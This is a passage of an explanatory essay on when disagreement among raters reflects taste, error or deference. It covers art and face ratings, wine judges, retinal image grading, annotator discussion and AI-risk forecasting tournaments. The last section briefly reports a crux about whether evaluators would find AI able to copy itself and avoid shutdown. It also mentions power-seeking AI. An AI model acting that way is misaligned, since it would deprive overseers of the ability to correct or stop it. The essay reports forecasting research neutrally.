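Vessel and colleagues suggest that people agree more about faces and landscapes because these matter to everyday decisions, whereas buildings and artworks are not relevant to everyone in the same way. That is plausible, but the experiments did not test it. The order can also differ between studies. Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, analysed ratings by Australian twins and found more agreement about scenes than about faces, and again the least about abstract images.

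How much raters agree depends on the question they are asked as well as the pictures they see. In *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces*, Albohn, Martinez and Todorov (2024) report that shared variance is larger than individual variance when people judge how masculine a face is, but smaller when they judge how trustworthy it is. Most people would say that trustworthiness is closer to a fact than attractiveness is, though a photograph may contain no evidence of trustworthiness. Large individual variance therefore does not reliably show that a question is a matter of taste.

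### Where private taste comes from

In *Individual aesthetic preferences for faces are shaped mostly by environments, not genes*, Germine, Russell and colleagues (2015) studied twins to find what causes private taste. The sample was 547 pairs of identical twins and 214 pairs of same-sex non-identical twins (Wellesley College, *New Study Shows Opinions About Beauty Are Shaped By Past Experiences*, 2015). They all rated the same 200 faces. Identical twins have nearly the same genes, while non-identical twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If genes shape individual preferences, identical twins should have more similar preferences than non-identical twins do.

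Identical twins agreed with each other only slightly more than non-identical twins did. According to Bignardi and colleagues, genetic differences explained 22% of the variation in individual preferences for faces in one study and 30% in a later one. In their own analysis of faces, scenes and abstract images, the average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.64 for identical twins, 0.60 for non-identical twins and 0.54 for strangers of the same sex and similar age. The analysis excluded anyone whose repeated ratings of the same images had a correlation below 0.5, so these figures describe fairly consistent raters.

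Identical twins raised together still disagree about many pictures. Experience presumably accounts for much of this disagreement, which would make private taste more than random noise. But a preference isn't legitimate just because it has a cause, since people also inherit poor eyesight and learn prejudices, and either could produce consistent differences in ratings.

### Wine judges who disagree with themselves

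The opposite problem arises in wine competitions, where much of the disagreement that looks like a difference in taste comes from judges being inconsistent. Robert Hodgson, a retired statistics professor and winemaker, tested judges' consistency at the California State Fair's wine competition. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a Major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) describes tests from 2005 to 2008 with between 65 and 70 judges each year. Judges tasted about 30 wines in a session without knowing what they were, and three of the glasses came from the same bottle.

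Only about 10% of the judges scored identical glasses of wine within a single medal category. Another 10% sometimes gave one of these glasses a bronze and another a gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked. Hodgson concluded that only about half of the four-person panels based their awards purely on the wine.

A preference for one style of wine can't explain why a judge scores the same wine differently within an hour or so. Tiredness or the taste of the previous glass might, and the judges would presumably regard such differences as accidents, which makes them noise in the narrow sense. Repeat tastings also give competition organisers a reason to drop inconsistent judges without deciding which wines are good.

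Hodgson (2009) then compared results across 13 American competitions. Of the 2,440 wines entered in more than three of them, 47% won a gold medal somewhere, and 84% of those gold medallists won nothing at another competition. Taken alone, these figures could reflect differences in taste between panels. But because some judges scored repeated glasses of the same wine inconsistently, inconsistency is probably part of the explanation, although the consistent judges may still have differed in personal taste.

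### Agreement that people pick up from each other

Shared taste can also mislead, because people may agree by following one another. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested this with a website called Music Lab, where more than 14,000 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the others into eight separate "worlds", each starting with no downloads, and also showed them how many times earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song.

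When visitors could see the download counts, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs were less popular. But different songs became hits in different worlds. The song "Lockdown" by 52metro ranked 26th among visitors who chose independently, first in one world and 40th in another.

Comparing several worlds shows that much of the agreement within a world was an accident of what its early visitors happened to choose. A researcher who saw only the world where "Lockdown" came first might have concluded that people shared a taste for it. Listeners did have some taste in common, since the songs that independent listeners liked best rarely did badly in any world and the ones they liked least rarely did well. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of liking, because people may download a song to find out why it is popular.

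Even raters who never see each other's choices may have been influenced by the same pictures, buildings and songs as they grew up. Chamberlain describes research in which adults and four-year-olds both paid attention to symmetrical patterns, but only the adults preferred them. This suggests that even a widely shared liking for symmetry may come partly from experience. One possible cause is the *mere exposure effect*, in which people come to prefer things just because they have seen them more often.

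If exposure alone made people like paintings, famous paintings might have their reputation largely because we see them often. *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (Meskin, Phelan and colleagues, 2013) tested whether exposure has the same effect on bad paintings. Over several weeks of lectures, students saw works by Thomas Kinkade, a commercially successful American painter of glowing cottages whom critics tend to dislike, and by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais. They saw some of the paintings more often than others. The students liked Kinkade's paintings less when they had seen them more often, but they did not like Millais's paintings less.

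Meskin and colleagues suggest that repeated viewing gave the students a chance to notice what was wrong with Kinkade's paintings. If so, more exposure would help people respond to a painting's quality. But the experiment compared only two painters, who differ in much more than quality. Very sweet pictures might become tiresome even if they are good of their kind. An experiment would need many more painters, good and bad, to separate these explanations.

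### Hume's qualified judges

In his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*, the philosopher David Hume argued that there can be a standard of taste that still leaves people some freedom to depart from it. He accepted that beauty depends on the observer's feelings, but he thought some people are better placed than others to have the right feelings. A good critic needs good sense, fine perception, practice, experience comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. Hume defined the standard of taste as the joint verdict of such critics.

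Hume illustrates fine perception with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two relatives of Sancho Panza taste wine from a large barrel. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. The other drinkers laugh at them until they empty the barrel and find an old key on a leather strap at the bottom. Finding the key resolves only part of the question, because it proves that both men had detected something real but not that the wine was any worse for it.

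Hume also allowed for differences that no standard can settle, which come from people's temperaments or from the customs of their time and country. He says that a man may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and that it would be pointless to argue him out of any of these preferences. Two qualified judges can therefore disagree without either being at fault.

The low agreement about abstract paintings is weak evidence against Hume, because most of the raters weren't the kind of judges he had in mind. Leder and colleagues' participants answered only about 35% of the questions on an art quiz correctly. A better test is whether people who know more about art agree more with one another. In *Warm, lively, rough?*, people rated artworks using terms common in writing about art, and those with more knowledge or interest agreed no more than the others. This is some evidence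 against Hume, although describing a painting as lively is different from judging how good it is. Viewers of whole artworks did agree consistently on a few scales, including warm or cold and happy or sad.

Hodgson's wine judges also had plenty of practice, and many were still inconsistent. Hume could reply that a judge who gives the same wine a bronze and a gold lacks fine perception and so isn't qualified. That seems fair, because the repeated-glass test doesn't depend on which wines the judge likes. Disqualifying a critic for preferring Kinkade to Millais would be different. If we remove everyone who disagrees with the verdict we expect, the remaining critics will agree, but we will learn nothing about the paintings from their agreement. Hume thought that whether somebody had the right qualities was a question of fact. We can test consistency directly, but it is harder to see how we would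 check for good sense or freedom from prejudice without looking at the critic's verdicts.

### The same numbers for taste and for error

Leder and colleagues told the rest of their participants to ignore their own taste and say how much people in general would like each picture. That question has a right answer, which a survey could find. If two women consistently disagree about how popular a painting is, at least one of them must be wrong, unless they have different groups of people in mind. Yet the results for paintings were similar to those from women who followed their own taste. The "private taste" component made up 38.2% of the variance, down from 46.5%, and 68% of the repeatable variation, down from 74%.

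The researchers calculated that component in the same way for both groups. It is natural to call it taste for the women who reported what they liked, but most of it must be error for those who estimated what other people liked. We can tell taste from error here only because we know which question each group answered.

The question raters are asked is often unclear. In one of Hönekopp's experiments, Asian, Black and white participants rated faces from all three groups and gave slightly higher scores to faces of their own race (3.5 on average) than to other faces (3.3). Hönekopp's analysis counts this difference towards private taste. Somebody who thinks attraction is purely personal may accept that, but anyone who wants raters to judge without favouring their own group will call it bias.

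Three judges on a wine panel might each repeatedly score some wines differently from the others. One likes the taste of oak more than the others do. Another can't smell the mould that sometimes spoils a cork, and so overrates tainted bottles. The third notices a trace of leather that everybody else misses. A variance calculation would count all three differences as private taste. Averaging the panel's scores would dilute all three, including the third judge's, which is better evidence about the wine than the other judges' scores.

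As with the VariErr annotators, it helps to ask which scores the judges would take back. A judge who learned that he couldn't smell cork taint would probably want to withdraw his scores for the tainted bottles, but the judge who likes oak would have no reason to withdraw his. The organisers would still have to decide whether the panel should report how much it enjoys a wine, what faults the wine has, or how well the wine would please their customers.

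## Medical images: whether experts who confer come to agree, and on what

Doctors who grade medical images often confer so that one who notices a faint sign can tell the others what to look for, and they might then come to agree. In the same way, a wine judge who noticed a trace of leather could tell the rest of the panel what to taste for if they talked before scoring.

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Screening programmes photograph the retina to catch it before people lose their sight. Graders place each photograph on a five-step scale: none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. One early sign is a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a vessel that may cover only a few pixels. Agreement between graders is often modest. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues,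 2017) cites earlier studies with kappas between 0.40 and 0.65.

### Three retina specialists and 1,813 photographs

Krause and colleagues had three retina specialists grade 1,813 usable photographs independently. The specialists then met and discussed each photograph they had disagreed on until all three accepted the same grade. Three general ophthalmologists also graded the photographs but did not confer. The table compares everyone's original grades with the specialists' final consensus, using a weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement more heavily the further apart the two grades are.

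| Original grades | Share of moderate or worse disease detected | Weighted kappa with the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Each retina specialist | 74% to 82% | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Majority of the retina specialists | 88% | 0.91 |
| Each ophthalmologist | 75% to 76% | 0.80 to 0.84 |
| Majority of the ophthalmologists | 84% | 0.87 |

The consensus differed from the specialists' own majority vote on 113 photographs, about 6% of the total. The consensus grade was more severe in 97 of these, including 80 that the majority had graded as healthy. Presumably one of the three specialists saw signs of disease in each of those 80 and persuaded the other two, whereas a vote would have discarded that specialist's finding.

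A retina specialist also looked for the cause of each of the 193 differences between the consensus and the ophthalmologists' majority. The most common cause was a missed microaneurysm (36%), followed by marks that might be either disease or an artifact, such as dust on the lens (20%), and spots that might be either a microaneurysm or a small haemorrhage (16%). All three concern what is in the eye, and a second look can correct mistakes of this kind.

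Other disagreements were about the scale. The specialists found that the standard definitions did not settle, for example, whether a photograph with numerous haemorrhages showed moderate or severe disease. They worked out more precise definitions, which resolved many of their disagreements, and said afterwards that they had been more precise than doctors usually are in practice. On these photographs they had agreed on where one grade ends and the next begins, rather than discovered something in the image.

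Their grades for macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina, show how much such a line can matter. A single photograph doesn't show thickness, so graders look for fatty deposits near the centre. Some specialists had counted deposits within two disc diameters of the centre (the optic disc is where the nerve leaves the eye), while the standard rule for these photographs allowed only one. The specialists settled on one. But for another set of photographs, which Krause and colleagues used to tune an algorithm, the rule was two. A photograph whose only deposits lay between one and two disc diameters from the centre could therefore get opposite grades in the two sets, even if the graders of each set all agreed.

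### Whether the consensus was right

Krause and colleagues had no independent check on the consensus. They measured everyone against it, including the three specialists who produced it. The procedure was also unlikely to catch a mistake all three had made, because they mainly discussed photographs they disagreed on.

Judged by the consensus, the three specialists individually missed about 25%, 26% and 18% of the cases of moderate or worse disease. As a rough estimate, if their misses were independent, all three would miss about 1.2% of these cases (0.25 × 0.26 × 0.18). The real share is probably higher, because a faint lesion is hard for all of them to see. The individual miss rates are also too low if they leave out cases that nobody noticed.

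The algorithm provides some indirect evidence for the consensus. Krause and colleagues trained it on more than 1.6 million photographs with grades that nobody had adjudicated. They then measured the probability that it gives a random photograph showing any disease a higher score than a random healthy one. When they gave the algorithm higher-resolution images, this probability rose from 0.952 to 0.984 with the consensus as the standard, but by only about 0.01 with the specialists' majority vote as the standard. We would expect this if the discussions had found tiny lesions that are really there, since low-resolution images blur them. It would be harder to explain if two specialists had merely given in to the third.

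However, Krause and colleagues had chosen the algorithm's settings using consensus grades from the same kind of discussion, so it was not fully independent. It also worked from the same sort of photograph as the specialists. Optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that measures the thickness of the retina, could show whether patients graded as having macular oedema really had swelling, but Krause and colleagues left that comparison to future work.

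Other screening studies have used weaker checks. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compared an algorithm with the regional graders in a national programme. When specialists had not adjudicated a photograph, the researchers accepted the grade if the algorithm and the regional grader agreed on it. If both had made the same mistake, it would have counted as correct for both.

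### The same discussion about a fact and about sarcasm

Krause's specialists had to keep talking until they agreed, so their agreement can't show whether each photograph had one right grade. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, let people remain divided, and used the same discussion procedure for both of their text tasks. Mechanical Turk workers judged whether Amazon reviews were sarcastic in one task, and whether a sentence said that a person had lived or died in a particular place in the other. An official rulebook defines what counts as saying so, and 25 of the 40 sentences had official answers.

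The 316 workers first labelled ten texts alone. The researchers then put workers who disagreed about a text into groups of three, each with one dissenter. The groups discussed the text in writing, under pseudonyms, in two rounds an hour apart. Each worker then privately chose one of the two original labels or a third option, "irresolvable". The researchers counted a disagreement as resolved only if everyone still in the group chose the same original label.

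If resolving a disagreement were a good sign that a question has a right answer, the groups should have resolved more disagreements about the sentences than about sarcasm. Schaekermann and colleagues do not report the share resolved in each task. In their statistical model, however, the odds of resolving a disagreement about sarcasm were about 1.8 times as high, other things being equal, although this difference was not statistically significant. Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, later reanalysed the data and found that workers had switched sides on 11.4% of the sarcasm labels and 7.6% of the sentence labels. They had changed about 3% of labels in each task to "irresolvable". (These percentages include some labels that nobody needed to discuss.)

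Several things did predict whether a group would agree:

- *The reason for the disagreement.* If everyone in a group called a case subjective, the odds of resolving it were 88% lower than if nobody did. Fuzzy definitions and contradictory evidence each lowered the odds by about three-quarters. But workers gave these reasons after the discussion, so some groups may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree.
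- *The size of the group.* Some workers dropped out, leaving one person on each side. These pairs resolved more disagreements than groups split two to one.
- *Who did the talking.* Groups were less likely to agree when their members had written similar amounts. When such groups did agree on a sentence, they were also less likely to be right. One possible explanation is that the person who wrote most often had the best evidence.

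Groups that blamed missing context were more likely to agree on the correct answer, perhaps because somebody could point out that the others were assuming things that were not in the sentence. But groups whose members thought the case needed an expert were more likely to agree on a wrong answer.

Discussion made workers' individual labels on the sentences significantly more accurate. Two smaller groups reconsidered their labels without discussion, one of them after seeing how others had voted, and neither showed a detectable improvement. This suggests that the arguments helped, not just taking a second look or learning that others disagreed.

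The improvement may have been small. Using a simpler measure and a different selection of labels, Khadar and colleagues found that accuracy on 21 of the sentences rose only from 47.2% to 48.9%. Even after discussion, workers did worse than the 50% expected from flipping a coin. In nearly all of their errors, they accepted that a sentence expressed something when, under the rulebook, it did not. The instructions were not to fill in missing information, but people who read that a woman is the mayor of a town will tend to assume she lives there. If everyone in a group makes that assumption, they have no disagreement to discuss.

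Khadar and colleagues also replaced the other workers with a chatbot that asked people to defend their labels. On the same 21 sentences, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 64.8%, though this comparison covers only 71 labels. The number of times people wrongly marked a sentence as expressing the relation fell from 25 to 16, while the number of times they rightly did so fell only from 18 to 17. No other workers could have pressured them, but the chatbot's questions may have hinted at an answer. Across both tasks, the share of labels that people were "very sure" about rose from 58% to 85%. People also became more confident about sarcasm, where there was no official answer to check their labels against.

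Schaekermann and colleagues also tested whether dissenters had simply given in. Groups that began split two to one ended up with the majority's original answer about half the time, which the researchers took as evidence against groupthink. But the other half included groups that stayed divided as well as groups that the dissenter won over. Suppose 50 of 100 groups had adopted the majority's answer, 40 had stayed divided and 10 had adopted the dissenter's. The test result would have been the same, even though the majority's answer had prevailed in 50 of the 60 groups that agreed. The researchers had also offered a bonus when a whole group chose the expert answer, which gave dissenters a reason to go along.

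### Missing context and different standards

People who lack context and people who apply different standards need different kinds of help. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, try to tell them apart by asking each rater to mark a range of acceptable scores instead of a single score. An item's *ambiguity* is the average width of the ranges. Its *disagreement* depends on how much the ranges overlap, after subtracting the overlap expected by chance. On a scale from 0 to 1, one rater's agreement with another is

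share of the first range that lies inside the second − width of the second.

Suppose one rater accepts scores from 0.2 to 0.4 and another accepts 0.3 to 0.5. Half of the first range lies inside the second, and both ranges are 0.2 wide, so the agreement is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. With ranges of 0.1 to 0.9 and 0 to 0.8, the overlap rises to 0.875, but the agreement falls to 0.875 − 0.8 = 0.075. The agreement is low because ranges this wide, from two very unsure raters, would overlap almost as much if placed at random. Chen and Zhang reverse the sign of the agreement to get the disagreement, and average it over the raters.

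They tested this on 50 pairs of words, which people rated for similarity, and 50 Wikipedia comments, which people rated for toxicity. Some raters saw extra context, either an example sentence for each word or the comment before the one they were rating. Others saw guidelines written by a separate group of workers, who had discussed items that people disagreed about. The table shows the effects on the most ambiguous tenth of the items and on the tenth with the most disagreement.

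| Task | Ambiguity, after adding context | Disagreement, after adding guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Word similarity | −21.4% | −22.2% |
| Toxicity | −25.7% | −11.2% |

A tenth of the items is only five per task, with about five ratings each. Items chosen for extreme scores usually look less extreme when new people rate them, so some of these reductions would have happened anyway. This is unlikely to explain all of them, because new people rated the items in every condition, yet only context significantly reduced ambiguity and only guidelines significantly reduced disagreement. When Chen and Zhang simulated choosing a remedy for each item, average ambiguity and disagreement over all the items fell, but not significantly.

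The two remedies also produce agreement in different ways. An example sentence can show raters which meaning of "bank" to consider. Under one of the guidelines, opposites such as light and dark count as similar, and under another, comments about policies rather than people are not toxic. Raters who follow these rules will agree more often, but their agreement is not evidence that light and dark were already similar.

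### Ways to limit deference

*A normative theory of luck* distinguishes two reasons why people may change their answers after learning what others think. They may believe the others know more, or they may feel uncomfortable going against the group. People can change their answers for either reason without hearing a good argument, so researchers have designed procedures that let experts exchange arguments with less pressure to conform.

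In the *Delphi method*, which dates from the mid-twentieth century, experts answer a questionnaire separately and explain their answers. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers and relevant arguments, then asks them to answer again. This continues for a fixed number of rounds or until they all agree. The experts are anonymous and never communicate directly, so a senior or forceful person has less influence. But the facilitator decides which arguments the experts see, and an expert who learns that her answer is far from the rest may still move towards them without a good reason.

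The *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a conversation but drops the goal of consensus. Experts research a question and make a private estimate. They then see everyone's estimates without names, and a facilitator helps them share evidence and check whether they understood the question the same way. The experts then make second private estimates, which the facilitator combines mathematically. An expert who isn't persuaded can keep her answer without holding up the group.

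*Adjudication* of medical images can mean several procedures, with different risks of deference. Krause's three specialists discussed their disagreements face to face and had to reach one grade, which left them open to pressure from one another. In *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images*, a senior retinal consultant settled any discrepancies, which avoids group pressure but makes the result depend on one person's judgment. In *Diagnostic accuracy of handheld fundus photography*, a third grader looked at photographs when the first two disagreed about whether disease was present, and the researchers took the median of the grades. The graders didn't have to persuade each other, but a grader who alone had spotted a lesion had no chance to point it out.

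A discussion can be just as useful when it is anonymous and argued carefully in writing. Schaekermann reports in *Human-AI Interaction in the Presence of Ambiguity* that giving medical experts' arguments more structure made their deliberation more efficient and no less reliable. In another of his experiments, ten medical generalists diagnosed difficult cases more accurately after reading specialists' deliberations. The generalists had not taken part in the discussions, so the text alone must have helped them, although they may have trusted the specialists' conclusions more than their arguments.

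### When estimates converge but do not improve

In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked students in Zurich factual questions about Swiss geography and crime. The students answered each question five times, and some of them saw other people's anonymous estimates between rounds. Those students' estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but their collective accuracy did not improve to match.

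The kitchen renovation from earlier shows how this can happen. Three people guess 6, 8 and 10 weeks, and the work takes 12. If they see one another's guesses and each moves halfway towards the average, the new guesses are 7, 8 and 9. The mean squared error of the individual guesses falls slightly, from 18.7 to 16.7. But their average is still 8 weeks, and the correct answer is now 3 weeks above the highest guess instead of 2.

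This may partly explain why other experiments look more favourable. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, groups of six estimated a proportion three times, and the median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then to 9.8 on a scale of 100. Individual errors could fall like this even if the groups' average estimates stayed the same. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in total and found that whether influence helps depends on how people's first estimates are distributed and how far a few people dominate the network.

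Exchanging arguments may also work better than exchanging numbers. *DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2021) cites research in which groups that conferred did better than their most knowledgeable member, and research in which small groups beat the average of a larger crowd. But we can tell that these groups did better only because their questions had answers to check against.

### Comparing panels that have not met

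Grant reviewers have no answer key, but different panels can review the same applications. For *Your Comments Are Meaner Than Your Score*, Pier and colleagues (2017) recruited experienced US National Institutes of Health reviewers and formed four panels, which each discussed and scored the same pool of applications. After discussion, reviewers within a panel agreed more, but the panels agreed less with one another. Reviewers often discussed what score particular comments deserved, and each panel seems to have developed its own standard.

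An observer in any one room would have seen experts converging. A better test of whether they are converging on a right answer is to give independent panels the same evidence and see whether their conclusions match. This test needs a baseline, because panels' averages vary less than individual scores even without discussion. If individual reviewers' scores for an application have a variance of 9 and each panel has three members, the variance of the panels' averages before discussion is 9/3 = 3. The table shows three kinds of discussion, all of which end with the members of each panel in complete agreement with one another.

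| What happens in the discussion | Variance within a panel | Variance between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Members settle on their average score | 0 | 3 |
| Members all adopt the score of one random member | 0 | 9 |
| Members share evidence that corrects their errors | 0 | less than 3 |

If the variance between panels falls below the baseline, the members probably did more than average their scores. Pier's panels moved in the opposite direction, as we might expect if people followed a dominant member or a local standard. The same comparison could work for medical images, and Krause and colleagues suggest comparing different adjudication groups as a next step. It could also work with the public data from Schaekermann and colleagues, in which up to 16 separate groups discussed each of the ten most ambiguous texts in each task. Academic conference organisers have tried something similar by sending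 some papers to two committees, and Music Lab compared how songs did in separate worlds.

Panels can fail to agree even when a question has a right answer, because they may not have the evidence to find it. For example, forecasters who debated the risk of human extinction from AI still disagreed widely afterwards, although that question has an answer.

Panels can also pass this test and be wrong. We can write a panel's answer as the sum of the truth, an error that all experts in the field share, and an error of the panel's own. Subtracting one panel's answer from another's cancels the truth and the shared error, so the test can only detect errors that differ between panels. For example, ten panels of retina specialists who had all learned to look for fatty deposits might agree that a patient had no macular oedema, and all be wrong because the retina was swollen but had no deposits. A panel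 with different training might notice something else in the photograph, and an OCT scan could show the swelling directly.

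## Extinction forecasts: disagreement that survives debate about a question with an answer

Human beings will either still exist in 2100 or they won't, and the answer doesn't depend on anyone's standards or tastes. If people still disagree after a long debate, it can't be because the question has no answer. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, has organised two debates about extinction and similar disasters, and the two sides were far apart at the end of both.

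### Prizes for changing people's minds

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were experts on threats such as AI, engineered diseases and nuclear war. The others were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, usually about events no more than two years ahead. *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the results, describes the hope that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to converge on good predictions.

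Participants made their own forecasts and revised them in teams over four stages. Each team also wrote up the main arguments its members had made. The organisers offered prizes for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so on long-range questions they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had proposed this kind of scoring.

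The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The first two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the last from its *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause (more than 10% of people die within five years) | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
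| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion had not materially changed either side's views. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

The medians don't reliably show what experts in general believe. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about extinction. About half of the experts also dropped out. The size of the gap may therefore depend on who took part, but that doesn't explain why the people who stayed failed to converge.

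Some of the gap may come from turning a vague belief into a number. Two people who both consider extinction "possible but very unlikely" could write down 1% and 0.01% even if their views barely differ. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds gave estimates of extinction risk nearly a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the institute's staff thought the tournament's participants would be less sensitive to the format. But Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

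People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear and biological threats. Arguments about AI alone wouldn't produce that pattern. More likely, people brought a general outlook to every question, much as some judges are severe in every case.

### Eight weeks between sceptics and the concerned

For a second debate, in April and May 2023, the institute chose people because they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and 11 people concerned about AI, all of them domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and other people in the effective altruism community had recommended the concerned participants.

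Over eight weeks, the participants read background material and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate may explain little of even this small change, because many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments they heard there.

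One possible reason is that the groups misunderstood each other. Rosenberg and colleagues think this unlikely, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But a reader who commented on the results noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's position left out that group's own first point, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. The omission may matter, because the probability people give to extinction depends on whether they think extinction or survival requires a long chain of unlikely events.

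The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both thought that AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of work by 2100 (the median probabilities were 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). They also gave similar probabilities, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years. But the median date by which they expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned, so much of the dispute is about how fast things will happen.

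Rosenberg and colleagues traced the remaining disagreement to differences in worldview. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned participants from the observation that a newly arrived, more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. Both observations are reasonable, and the participants had no agreed way to decide which was the better precedent for AI. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted were useful for forecasting.

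### Looking for a question that would close the gap

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change people's forecasts a lot. Most would resolve by 2030, so the groups could learn something long before 2100.

A dramatic event isn't necessarily a crux. In an example from the project's code, the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, Eve puts the risk of catastrophe from AI at 3% and the chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030 at 15%. Her forecast of catastrophe would still be 3% if the attack happened, so the question has no value to her as a crux.

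One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics would take such a demonstration more seriously than a theoretical argument. If no group found this by 2030, the concerned participants would be less worried, because AI would have improved for years without showing these abilities.

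Yet Rosenberg and colleagues expected one of their best cruxes to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, or 5%. Two people can agree that a question matters and still expect to remain far apart, as an invented example shows. A concerned woman puts the risk at 20% and thinks METR has a 50% chance of finding these abilities. She would move to 25% if METR found them and 15% if it didn't. A sceptical man puts the risk at 0.1% and thinks METR has a 10% chance of finding them. He would move to 0.55% if it did and 0.05% if it didn't.

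Both are consistent, because each person's two possible forecasts, weighted by that person's own probabilities, average out to the current one. But each should expect the other's forecast to move toward their own. On average, his probabilities imply that her forecast will fall from 20% to 16%, and hers imply that his will rise from 0.1% to 0.3%. Whatever METR reports, their forecasts will still be at least about 15 percentage points apart.

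The two groups also tended to have different cruxes. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about AI alignment, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Answering one group's questions would often do little to change the other group's forecasts. Short-term economic effects, which people often raise in arguments about AI, were not strong cruxes for either group.

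### How the same evidence can leave people apart

Even perfect reasoners can react this way if they start from different assumptions. Suppose one person starts with a 20% probability of catastrophe (odds of 1 to 4) and another with 0.1% (odds of 1 to 999), which are close to the two groups' final medians. Both then learn something that is three times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

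Bayes' rule multiplies each person's odds by three. The first person's odds become 3 to 4, a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. The second person's become 3 to 999, a probability of 3/1,002, or about 0.3%. They agree about what the evidence means and neither has made a mistake, but the gap between their probabilities has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 43.

If they keep receiving independent evidence of the same strength, they do eventually agree:

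| Pieces of evidence | Starts at 1 to 4 | Starts at 1 to 999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 43% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 87% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 99.5% | 42% |
| 10 | more than 99.9% | 98% |

Evidence against the catastrophe would close the gap sooner. After four pieces of evidence that are each three times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is, the first person is at 0.3% and the second at about 0.001%. Their odds still differ by a factor of about 250, as they did at the start, but the gap in percentage points has almost disappeared.

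This calculation assumes that both people give the evidence the same weight, but participants in the adversarial collaboration often didn't. If one person treats a long theoretical argument as threefold evidence and the other treats it as worthless, discussing it will change only the first person's forecast.

It is also hard to say what the right starting odds would be. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die that you know has a star on one face but that could have stars on as many as four. The probability of rolling a star is 1/6 if you count only the known star and 4/6 if you count every face that could have one. The sceptics rely on demonstrated dangers, which resembles the first approach, while the concerned group is willing to reason about possible dangers, which resembles the second. With the die, someone could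 check the answer by looking at all the faces.

The participants disagreed about a probability, which also complicates using these debates to test persistence. Both groups' medians were well below 50%, so the typical member of each would have answered no if the institute had asked only whether a catastrophe would happen. A catastrophe will either happen or not, but the evidence available in 2023 may not have supported one correct probability, so some of the disagreement may have been legitimate.

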